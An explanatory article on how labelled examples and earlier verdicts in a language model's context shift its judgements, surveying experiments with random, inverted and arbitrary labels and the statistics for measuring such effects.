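# How language models use earlier labelled examples and prediction histories in their judgements

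## What are labelled examples and prediction histories?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Companies and researchers now use such models as judges, to sort customer reviews, mark exam answers, check code or moderate comments. When a model judges an item, the text it is given often contains other verdicts. These may come from labelled examples (also called demonstrations), which are inputs with an answer attached, or from a prediction history, which consists of earlier answers, scores or choices that the model produced or an experimenter wrote in. Either can change the next verdict without changing the model itself.

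### How earlier text reaches the next answer

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of how a language model produces text. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is all the text it has before it when it produces its next output, including what it has just produced.

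An earlier label affects the output in the same way. The network computes P(next token | context), where the bar means "given", and this probability depends on everything in the context, including any labels. This involves no training, which would adjust the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network computes. A prompt changes only the activations, the intermediate values the network computes for this particular text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model loses whatever it picked up from a conversation when the conversation ends.

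In-context learning occurs when examples in the context change a model's answers without changing its weights. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether "learning" is the right word for this. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found earlier researchers split between those who thought models were running a general learning algorithm and those who doubted that models learned anything from how inputs were paired with labels (*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*).

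Chat interfaces display messages separately, but software joins them into a single sequence of tokens, usually with markers for each speaker's role, before the network processes them (Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the conversion). The model also doesn't normally remember the conversation between requests. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer's program sends the full history each time, and the earlier replies in it "don't have to come from Claude", the company's model. The developer can write them instead, so experimenters can supply a model with answers it never gave.

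### One review, four prompts

Suppose a model has to classify the product review "Great sound, but the strap broke within a week" as Positive or Negative. The table describes four contexts in which the model might receive the review.

| Version | What the context contains |
|---|---|
| No examples | An instruction to answer Positive or Negative, then the strap review. |
| Labelled examples | The same instruction, then "Works perfectly, would buy again" with the label Positive and "Stopped charging after two days" with the label Negative, then the strap review. All of it stands in one message. |
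| The model's own earlier answers | The same instruction and the same two reviews, but each review is a separate user message, and a reply in the model's role follows it: Positive after one, Negative after the other. The strap review is the newest user message. |
| An earlier score for this item | The instruction and the strap review, plus a line stating that another judge gave this review 3 out of 10 for positivity. |

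Prompting a model without labelled examples is called zero-shot prompting, and including some is called few-shot prompting. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, includes a few-shot prompt much like the one in the table, with three short product reviews labelled Positive, Neutral and Negative.

The labelled examples and the chat history contain the same two reviews and the same two answers. If they affected the judgement of the strap review differently, the cause would have to be how they are presented. The score of 3 out of 10 differs because it concerns the review that the model must now judge. A verdict on another review can show what the labels mean, how strict the judging has been, or how often each answer comes up, but it contains no information about this strap. Experiments on the two situations therefore test different things. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) put yes/no verdicts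 on other items before the test item, such as ratings of other meals before asking whether a given meal is healthy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the latitude of a city, then asked again with the first answer either shown or blanked out.

It also matters whether the context attributes the verdict to a developer who supplies example answers, the model itself, a user with an opinion, or another judge. Temkit separates the effect of a model's own past answers from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, because no user in those prompts expresses a view. The named source need not be real. Kumaran and colleagues told their models that advice came from a second language model, but the experimenters chose the answers themselves.

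Finally, the context may or may not state whether the earlier verdict was right. Labelled examples usually imply that it was, since a developer offers them as the pattern to follow, but a chat history normally gives no indication. Kumaran and colleagues told the model how accurate its adviser was on questions with two options, with figures ranging from 50% to 100%. Given such a figure, we can use probability theory to calculate how far the model's confidence should move. Without one, it takes more argument to show that a shift in the verdict is a mistake.

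Experimenters also change the labels. Random labels are drawn without regard to the inputs, so "Works perfectly" might get either answer and the labels follow no rule. Inverted (or flipped) labels swap the answers consistently, so "Works perfectly" becomes Negative and "Stopped charging" becomes Positive. Arbitrary labels, such as foo and bar, have no meaning for the task. Wei and Zhou (2023) explain in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that a model given such labels can do the task only by working out from the examples which kind of review goes with which word. These methods are all behavioural probing, which means inferring how a model works from how its outputs change when its inputs change. The outputs are always compared with those from a comparison condition, a version of the prompt that differs in one chosen respect. In activation patching, researchers instead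 copy internal states from one run of the network into another and observe what happens to the answer.

### Priors and log-odds

When a model judges the strap review, it already tends toward certain answers because of its training. This tendency is its prior, and researchers usually estimate it by asking the model zero-shot. Kossen and colleagues use the term "pre-training preference", and note that models already do much better than guessing on many standard language tasks without any examples. A prior can also be specific to one question. Kumaran and colleagues used the model's confidence in its first answer to each question as the prior for that question. These are estimates, because a zero-shot answer still depends somewhat on the instruction's wording and, if the answer is sampled, on chance.

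We can measure a shift away from the prior as a change in log-odds. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple way to get a sentiment verdict from a language model. The prompt ends just before the verdict, and we compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". They are zero when the two answers are equally likely, above zero when "positive" is more likely, and below zero when "negative" is.

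Suppose that with no examples the model gives the strap review a probability of 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 0.41. With some earlier verdicts placed before the review, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55. The ratio falls to 0.82 and the log-odds to −0.20. The earlier verdicts have shifted the log-odds by −0.61 and changed the answer from Positive to Negative.

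Suppose the same push of −0.61 applies to a second review that starts at 0.95 for Positive. The log-odds drop from about 2.9 to about 2.3, which leaves Positive at 0.91, so the verdict doesn't change. Counting only final verdicts would show an effect on the strap review and none on this one, although the push was the same size in both. This is a good reason to look at probabilities when they are available, and Kossen and colleagues argue for doing so because confidence can change a great deal while accuracy hardly changes. When probabilities are not available, repeating the prompt is a rougher substitute. Temkit ran every prompt ten times and used the fraction of "yes" or "no" answers.

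### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How a model uses earlier verdicts may depend on how its developers trained it. They begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but may not follow the instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that received "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued with "The small dog crossed the road."

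Examples were a way around this problem, because a base model given three labelled reviews will tend to continue with a label. Few-shot prompting of large models goes back to Brown and colleagues (2020), who gave GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, tasks and demonstrations only as text, without updating its weights. They found that larger models had much better few-shot performance, and that GPT-3 sometimes came close to the best systems trained for a specific task.

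An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on a large collection of requests paired with suitable responses. These collections can include the task in the table. Jurafsky and Martin give a sample that pairs a request for the sentiment of "The show was a big disappointment" with the answer Negative. An instruction-tuned model may therefore have a stronger prior for a sentiment question than a base model does, and depend less on examples. Developers usually add preference alignment, which raises the probability of responses that people or other models preferred.

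Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and they write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning enters the context between the earlier verdicts and the new one, so the earlier verdicts can affect the answer directly or through what the model writes about them. It also makes measurement harder, because the next token after the prompt is no longer the verdict. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that thinking is always on for several of the company's current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. On its models after Claude 4.5, Anthropic also no longer lets developers supply the opening words of the final reply, such as "The answer is (". Developers could previously use this option to make the verdict come first. They can still write earlier replies into the conversation.

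Developers still use few-shot prompting, though newer models need it less than base models did. The same guide from Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and it advises developers to vary them so the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. OpenAI says its reasoning models generally do better than its GPT models on tasks with only high-level guidance.

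### Where such contexts arise

In few-shot classification, as with the product reviews, a developer deliberately puts the earlier verdicts in the context. In batch grading, they accumulate because many items are run through one conversation, which uses fewer resources than opening a new one for each. Temkit raises a concern about how this affects a code reviewer that has just rejected ten submissions in a row and now gets the eleventh. Even if all ten rejections were deserved, they are not evidence about the eleventh submission.

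In a revision loop, the model sees an earlier verdict on the same item it is now judging. A program returns the model's draft or answer and asks the model to check it, and the model may then correct an error or make a needless change. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of systems for long tasks, reports work that splits this job into detecting, locating and correcting errors. The survey also distinguishes a model that checks itself unaided from one that has external information to use, such as several candidate database queries that a program can compare.

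The longest histories come from agents, which are language models that can act by calling other programs. In the common design called ReAct, the model writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation, and the whole record becomes context for the next round. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run in which a search for "Front Row" fails. The failure and a list of similar titles stay in the context and help the model succeed with its next search, for "Front Row (software)". *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that the record can also do damage: after one early wrong answer, every later reply may follow consistently from the error and show none of the usual symptoms of failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for the way a model's past errors in the context lead to further errors. One remedy it tries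 is to keep only the most recent turns, which suits tasks where each step depends on little that came before.

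## How do experiments show which part of the context mattered?

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 100 of a task, and its record of earlier steps already contains ten mistakes. Those mistakes may have led to the new one, but so may the length of the record, because language models often do worse with long contexts whatever is in them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separated the two explanations by giving models rewritten histories in which either none or a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. If accuracy falls between step 1 and step 100 of an error-free history, past errors can't be the cause. The clean and faulty histories are equally long, so length can't explain a difference in accuracy between them at step 100.

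Most experiments on labelled examples and prediction histories change one property of the context and hold the rest fixed. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four such properties of labelled examples: the pairing of inputs with labels, the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of possible labels, and the format. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), Piao, Liao and colleagues tested models that take audio. They deleted first the rule about how to format the answer and then the description of the task, while keeping the recordings and example answers the same. After the format rule was deleted, one model's rate of correctly formatted answers fell from 99% to 69%, although the examples still showed the right format.

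What a comparison between two prompts can show depends on how the prompts differ. Temkit compared a fresh conversation with one that already held 50 verdicts, half "yes" and half "no". A shift in the answers could come from having any history at all or from that history consisting of judgements, so Temkit also ran a version with 50 trivia questions and answers in place of the verdicts. On code review, the balanced verdicts shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's share of "no" answers by 30 percentage points on average, while the trivia shifted it by 5, too little to distinguish from zero with 21 test items. For Llama 3.2 3B the shifts were 45 and 18 points, so some of the effect on that model came from having any history at all.

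### The main conditions

| Condition | What it keeps | What it removes or changes |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | The instruction and the test item | All examples |
| Correct labels | Inputs, label words, format and the true pairing | Nothing; this is the usual reference |
| Random labels | Inputs, label words and format | Any rule that links inputs to labels |
| Inverted labels | Inputs, label words, format and a consistent rule | The usual meaning of the labels |
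| Arbitrary labels | Inputs, format and a consistent rule | Label words that mean something for the task |
| One repeated label | Inputs, format and one label word | Any contrast between the classes |
| Earlier answer shown | The question and the model's first answer | Nothing; this is the reference for the next two rows |
| Earlier answer hidden | The question and a placeholder | The content of the first answer |
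| Earlier answer attributed to someone else | The question and the visible answer | The statement that the answer is the model's own |
| History corrected | Number of turns and format | All earlier errors |
| History filled with errors | Number of turns and format | The correctness of a chosen share of earlier answers |

An experimental condition may change more than the factor it is meant to test. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, but they also removed the wording that described the task, which would have given the model a hint. Their arbitrary-label prompts therefore differ from their correct-label prompts in two ways. They also found that models associated some of the arbitrary labels with a particular class, such as "0" with negative. To cancel this out, they drew a new assignment of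 symbols to classes for every prompt. Kumaran and colleagues' method of hiding an answer also made an extra change. They told the model that they had replaced its first answer with "xx", which adds a sentence that the version with a visible answer lacks. They used the version with a hidden answer and no advice as their baseline, because any change of answer there must come from random sampling or small differences in wording.

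### What three simple strategies predict

Suppose a task has two labels that are equally common among the test items, and a model's prior gives the right answer 90% of the time. The model might ignore the examples and rely on its prior, copy from the examples (for instance, by repeating the last label), or learn the rule they demonstrate. Learning the rule here means judging the item as before, then reporting the judgement in whatever way the examples use the labels. The table gives the percentage of true answers under each strategy, except in the row for arbitrary labels, which gives the percentage of answers that follow the code in the examples.

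| Condition | Relies on its prior | Copies the last label | Learns the demonstrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 90 | 90 (nothing to copy) | 90 (nothing to learn) |
| Correct labels | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Random labels | 90 | 50 | 90 if it falls back on its prior |
| Inverted labels | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Arbitrary labels | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| One repeated label | 90 | 50 | 50 |

Inverted and arbitrary labels can separate a model that uses its prior from one that learns the rule, but correct labels can't. When every example has the same label, copying and rule learning give the same answers, because "every item gets this label" is itself a rule that fits all the examples. The 50% in that row also comes from the model getting every item of one class right and every item of the other class wrong. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) therefore scored only the items whose true label was missing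 from the examples.

Real models may not follow any single one of these strategies. A model that copied the label of the most similar example, rather than that of the last example, would look much like a rule learner.

### Two ways to score 50%

When the labels are inverted, a model that ignores the examples gets 90 of 100 items right, and a model that reverses every judgement gets 10 right. A model that ignores the examples on half of the items and reverses its judgement on the other half gets 45 right in the first half and 5 in the second, for a total of 50. A model that guessed at random would also get about 50, without using the items or the examples.

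Repeated runs can distinguish a mixture of reversed and unreversed answers from random guessing if the mixture has some structure. If the model always reverses its answers on certain items and never on others, ten calls with the same prompt will give the same answer every time for nearly every item, whereas ten random guesses would all agree on only about one item in 500. If some sets of examples make the model reverse every answer and other sets have no effect, accuracy will be near 90% in some runs and near 10% in others, whereas random guessing on 100 items will usually score between 40% and 60%. Consistency alone doesn't show reversal, because a model that always answers "Positive" is also consistent and scores 50%. The experimenter has to compare each answer with the model's zero-shot answer to the same item and check the two classes separately.

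Log-odds can distinguish a model that reverses its answer on half the items from one that is guessing, without repeated calls. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the model's preferred answer were about 2.9 (a probability of 0.95) before it saw any examples. If the model then reverses on half the items, the log-odds will be near −2.9 on those items and stay near 2.9 on the rest. If it is guessing, they will be near zero on every item. Neither log-odds nor repeated calls can detect reversal that happens at random on every call, independently of the item and the examples, because each answer would then have a probability of one half on every item and the outputs would be identical to coin tosses.

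*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a result very close to this example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of the items in a film-review dataset correctly with no examples. With eight inverted examples, 47.4% of its answers matched the true labels and 52.6% matched the inverted ones. Krishna Kumar takes this as evidence of incoherent output that satisfies neither the true labels nor the demonstrated rule. The percentages don't establish that, because with two labels, any answer that misses the true label must match the inverted one, so the second figure is always 100 minus the first. The paper's key measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label. The two labels always differ, so the rate is zero by definition and is not evidence about the models. To tell whether the model was mixing the two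 labellings or guessing, we would need its answers to each item across the study's five example sets, or the log-odds.

When Kossen and colleagues gave four Falcon models random labels on the same film-review task, all four assigned lower probabilities to the true answers than they did with correct labels, but accuracy fell substantially for only one. But log-odds can make a small change in probability look large. A move from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point, yet it shifts the log-odds by 2.3, more than many changes that reverse a verdict. It therefore makes sense to report both accuracy and log-odds.

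### Random labels and inverted labels test different things

If an experimenter draws random labels for 16 examples on a two-label task, about eight will be correct by chance, and the wrong labels will roughly cancel the influence of the correct ones. If all 16 labels are inverted, they influence the model in the same direction. A model could therefore do almost as well with random labels as with correct ones and still change many of its answers when the labels are inverted. Good performance with random labels shows that the model didn't need the pairing of inputs with labels for this task, perhaps because its prior was enough, but not that it is unable to use the pairing.

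The two tests also differ in what counts as a right answer. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, score answers against the true labels when they randomise the example labels, and against the new rule when they invert them. A model that reversed every judgement in the 90% example would score 10% by the true labels and 90% by the new rule, so inversion results from different papers may look contradictory even when they agree.

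Making every label wrong is the same as inverting the labels only when there are two possible labels. With three, such as "hate", "neutral" and "non-hate", an experimenter could label every example wrongly without following any consistent rule. Researchers also randomise labels differently. Min and colleagues usually picked each label with equal probability, while Wang and colleagues shuffled the existing answers among the questions, which keeps the number of each label unchanged. Picking labels with equal probability can change how common each one is, and that may affect the model's answers separately from the effect of breaking the link between examples and labels.

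### Why example sets and orders need resampling

Results can depend on the particular examples chosen and on their order. Liu gave the small model Pythia-1B eight examples with balanced labels, which should be an easy comparison condition. Accuracy on the scored class averaged 56% but varied by ±35 percentage points between random seeds (the numbers that fix each random draw). With a single seed, Liu might easily have got 20% or 90%. The larger Qwen3-8B averaged 86%, ±7 points. In one of the Pythia-1B tests, the seeds changed only the order of the same eight examples.

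Researchers deal with this by averaging over many draws of examples. Min and colleagues used five sets for most of their models, Kossen and colleagues used up to 500, and Pan and colleagues drew a new set for every test item. Using the same sets in the same order in both conditions also helps, because otherwise a difference between correct and inverted labels might only mean that one condition got better examples.

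### Why items are the unit of evidence

Asking the same question ten times doesn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about how a model treats questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in an average score into a part that comes from which questions the experimenter happened to pick and a part that comes from random variation in the answers. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

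(variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n.

Asking each question more times shrinks only the second term, which comes from variance within questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. With 100 questions and one answer each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the average) is 5 percentage points. Ten answers per question reduce it to about 3.2, and no number of repeats can reduce it below 2.9. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give about 1.6, half the true figure.

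Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, doesn't solve this. An answer with a probability of 0.51 then looks as certain as one with 0.99, and Miller shows in a similar true/false example that a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions. Miller recommends using the next-token probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first, and otherwise averaging repeated samples for each question.

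Temkit's study shows how much a result can depend on whether measurements of the same item are treated as independent. The study includes 84,088 calls but only 63 test items. After combining the ten repeats of each prompt, which mostly agreed, Temkit had 8,387 measurements, about 133 per item. Temkit estimated that these carried as much information as about 870 independent measurements. For content moderation, the effect was highly significant in a test that treated the measurements as independent. When Temkit resampled whole items instead, the 95% interval for the effect size ran from −0.23 to +0.01, which just includes zero.

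Experimenters can recover much of the lost precision by testing every item in both conditions and analysing the difference for each item, since a hard item tends to be hard in both. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the gain when comparing two models on 164 coding problems. A difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if each model answers each problem once and the experimenter compares their overall averages, but only 2 to 4 points if the experimenter averages repeated answers and compares the models problem by problem. The same calculation applies to one model under two prompts.

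Sometimes even the items aren't independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases, which reduces 670 judged answers to 52 units. The 250 relevance questions in *JudgeSense* (2026) come from only 50 search topics, though resampling by topic didn't change the study's conclusions. If a claim is about language models in general, the models are a sample too. *GYROval* (2026) reports that tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models, and Temkit's panel had twelve.

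## Do the labels in the examples have to be correct?

Wrong labels on the examples in a prompt may cause almost no change in a model's accuracy. Min and colleagues reported this in 2022, and it was surprising because a conventional classifier trained on random labels learns nothing useful. In later experiments, this held mainly when the model could already do the task without the examples, and wrong labels often lowered the model's confidence even when accuracy stayed the same.

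### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They count these as 12 models because they used each one in two ways. The direct method calculates the probability of each label after an input, such as a review. The channel method puts the label first and compares the probability of the review's text after each label. Of the 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or hate speech, and 10 were multiple-choice tasks. Most prompts contained 16 examples.

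Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so Min and colleagues also made every label wrong on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts full of examples, got 92% of the benefit of correctly labelled examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. The larger GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

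Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their tests. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, in which the model has to produce a label and so needs examples that show the options. The drop was at most 2 points with the channel method, in which the model is given the label and doesn't have to produce it. Giving inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was about as bad as giving no examples, and sometimes worse.

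Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format them, while the judgement comes from pretraining. If so, a developer with unlabelled reviews could label them at random and do nearly as well as with correct labels.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the averages. With the direct method, three of the models did not do significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could hardly make them less accurate there. Some large effects also do not show up in the averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

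### When wrong labels do harm

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at the datasets individually. They varied the share of correct labels in the examples and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct).

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to wrong labels. Across 17 classification datasets, it was 0.309 in the main set-up, so accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with all-wrong labels than with all-correct ones. For individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones.

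Much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from reasonable choices about how to run the test. Yoo and colleagues show that random labels appear to have a small effect with the channel method on five datasets, and a much larger one with the direct method on all 17, scored by accuracy. Sensitivity to the labels also rose with the number of examples and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail, presumably because the model then relied less on the examples to work out the task. Most of the datasets with the lowest sensitivity were ones where the models could hardly do the task.

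The importance of the drop also depends on how much the examples help overall. Yoo and colleagues divide the accuracy lost with random labels by the accuracy gained from giving correctly labelled examples instead of none. Suppose random labels reduce accuracy from 80% to 75%. The correct labels account for a quarter of the benefit if the model scored 60% without examples, and all of it if the model scored 75%.

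The 80-point gap on hate speech may exaggerate how much the model learned from the labels. Suppose 90% of the comments in a dataset are harmless. Most correctly labelled examples will then be marked "harmless", and if we flip every label, most will be marked "hateful". A model that always gave the most common label in the examples would drop from 90% accuracy to 10%, also an 80-point gap, without connecting any comment to its label. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by balancing the labels in the examples for several lopsided datasets. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label frequency explains only part of the effect.

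### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan and colleagues proposed that examples help in two ways. In task recognition, the model works out from the examples which familiar task it faces, then applies what it knows from pretraining. Seeing film reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" is enough for this, even if the labels are on the wrong reviews. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from the way inputs and labels are paired. If a model uses only recognition, its prediction satisfies

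P(answer | test item, labelled pairs) = P(answer | test item, inputs, labels),

where the right-hand side contains the same inputs and labels but not the information about which goes with which.

To separate task recognition from task learning, the paper compares random labels, which allow only recognition, with arbitrary labels such as 0 and 1, which require task learning. Correct labels allow both.

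Pan and colleagues ran these tests on 16 classification datasets with three families of base models. With random labels, the models performed much the same whatever their size and however many examples they saw. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points better than guessing after eight examples. With arbitrary labels, performance started low and rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones, but the largest LLaMA model did not. The advantage of correct labels over random ones therefore grew with model size. This helps explain why Min and colleagues found so little effect, since most of their tests used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

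Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured the two abilities at different points in pretraining and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did at in-context learning overall.

Success with arbitrary labels does not quite prove that a model has learned a new task. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to work out that 1 means good. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. Their results partly fit this interpretation, because performance with arbitrary labels improved less with model size when the underlying task was harder, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

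Kossen and colleagues devised a harder test using private messages that two of them had sent each other. The model had to say who wrote each message. It might have learned in pretraining how writing styles differ in general, but not how these two people write, so it had to learn that from correctly labelled examples. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and among the LLaMA-2 models the larger ones did best.

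### Why accuracy can stay the same

In Kossen and colleagues' random-label experiment, most of the Falcon models lost confidence but little accuracy on film reviews. The experiment also covered LLaMA models and eight other tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the context. When a model could do a task with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For the largest LLaMA-2 model on film reviews, the average log-probability of the true label fell by 0.51. That is equivalent to a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.57, which needn't change the model's answer when there are only two options. In other tests accuracy fell too, and for some of the LLaMA models it approached the level of guessing.

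They suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min and colleagues didn't measure probabilities, and only one of their models had over 20 billion parameters. They also always used 16 examples, although wrong labels do more damage when there are more examples. Some of their tasks may also have been too hard for the models.

A simple calculation shows how the findings fit together. Suppose that, without examples, a model gives the right verdict on a film review a probability of 0.80, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. Suppose also that seeing any examples adds 1 to the log-odds by making the task clear, and that correct pairings add another 1.5. Random pairings cancel out on average, while wrong ones subtract 1.5. When the task is to identify a message's author, the model has no prior to strengthen, so only the pairings affect its answer. The probabilities of the right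 answer are as follows.

| Examples in the context | Film review | Author of a message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Random labels | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Correct labels | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Every label wrong | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The model classifies the film review correctly in every row, so only the probabilities show that it used the labels. On the authorship task, the same use of the labels determines its answer. A larger model that draws more from each pairing would be more sensitive to the labels on both tasks, as Pan and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues found. If the wrong labels subtracted 3 instead of 1.5, the answer on the film review would change too.

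The calculation understates the harm of random labels in one respect. Kossen and colleagues found that models become less certain as random labels accumulate, which is reasonable when the labels have no pattern. They also found that the examples never fully override the model's prior. When the examples consistently contradicted it, the models learned to follow them to some extent, but remained less certain than with ordinary labels however many examples they saw. These experiments didn't include models trained on human preferences, as most chat models now are.

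### Shuffled labels in audio models

Piao and colleagues ran the random-label test on two of the audio models they studied, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. They gave the models up to eight recordings with example answers and no written description of the task, then shuffled the answers among the recordings. The models still kept to the answer format as well as before, and they recognised speakers' emotions about as well. Only Qwen2.5-Omni got worse at recognising a speaker's gender, and only when it had many examples. Both models became noticeably worse at transcribing speech.

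Piao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Their data had only four emotions and two genders, and the model can infer the task from these labels even if each one is attached to the wrong recording. A transcript, however, can be any sentence. A recording followed by an unrelated sentence doesn't look like transcription, so the model may need the correct pairing just to recognise a task it already knows. Pan and colleagues' distinction, in which recognition never depends on the pairing, fits such open-ended tasks less well.

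The researchers also blocked the models from attending to parts of the examples while answering. When the models couldn't access the example labels, accuracy on emotion and gender fell to nearly zero. Guessing between two genders would score about 50%, so the models must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. The labels mattered more than the recordings in the classification tasks, but the recordings also had some influence. Blocking them usually did less harm, although it made transcription much worse and ruined gender recognition in Qwen2.5-Omni.

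### Examples that a model labels itself

If labels needn't be perfect, a model could write its own. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer a large pool of unlabelled items and state their confidence in each answer. They then used the most confident tenth as examples. With no human labels, this improved GPT-4o-mini's results on all 16 datasets, which covered classification, translation and reasoning. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 78% in sorting bank customers' queries, and from 40% to 65% on questions about dates. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Gu and colleagues report results for the number of examples that worked best on each dataset.

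These examples give the model no new information about the right answers. They may help by showing the kind of input and answer to expect, as in the random-label experiment, and by letting the model use its judgements on easy items when it judges harder ones. The inputs alone seem to help much less. *MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding questions without answers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only small and unstable gains. The paper's method has a model label the items most closely related to a few that people have already labelled.

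Mistakes in labels a model writes itself still do harm. In another test, Gu and colleagues added self-labelled examples to 16 correct ones. With the confidence filter, the larger set did at least as well as the 16 alone on every task. Without the filter, it did worse in 20 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. We can't attribute the whole difference to wrong labels, because the filter also changes which items appear, and a model is usually most confident about easy ones.

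An experiment by Gu and colleagues gives some idea of how much better labels would help on reasoning tasks. They compared their method with one that keeps a model's worked solution only if the final answer is known to be correct. Checking the answers raised accuracy from 42% to 55% on difficult science questions and from 79% to 89% on questions about dates. On the three other reasoning tasks, it changed accuracy by three percentage points or less.

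Labelling items in rounds, with the model's earlier labels as examples for the next round, carries a further risk. When Gu and colleagues chose each new batch only for its similarity to items the model had already labelled, the examples became too alike and biased the model's later answers. They compare this to confirmation bias, in which a system trained on its own guesses reinforces its errors. Choosing at least half of each batch for variety worked best, and labelling in rounds this way improved accuracy by up to 6.8% over labelling everything at once.

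### A task that the prior can't solve

Current models can already do many of the tasks in the early experiments, so it's hard to tell whether they need the labels. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) use a task whose answers can't come from pretraining. They place fruits at random on a grid and give the model a list of the fruits passed on a random walk across it. The model also sees several pairs of fruits, such as lime and fig, in which the second is two steps to the right of the first. It must then name the fruit two steps to the right of a new one.

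Earlier researchers had found that both open and closed models fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 complete examples, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. Every example had a different arrangement of fruits, so the model couldn't copy an answer from it. Accuracy rose for every model they tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 examples, although the prompt told it to answer without explanation.

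The answers in the examples had to be correct for the models to do well. When Matsutani and colleagues replaced them with random fruits, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models fell substantially. But the models had partly learned a shortcut from the correct answers. On a grid of 16 fruits, the six pairs and the fruit in the question use up 13, and the right answer is always among the three left over. Examples with correct answers show both this pattern and the intended rule, and random answers remove both.

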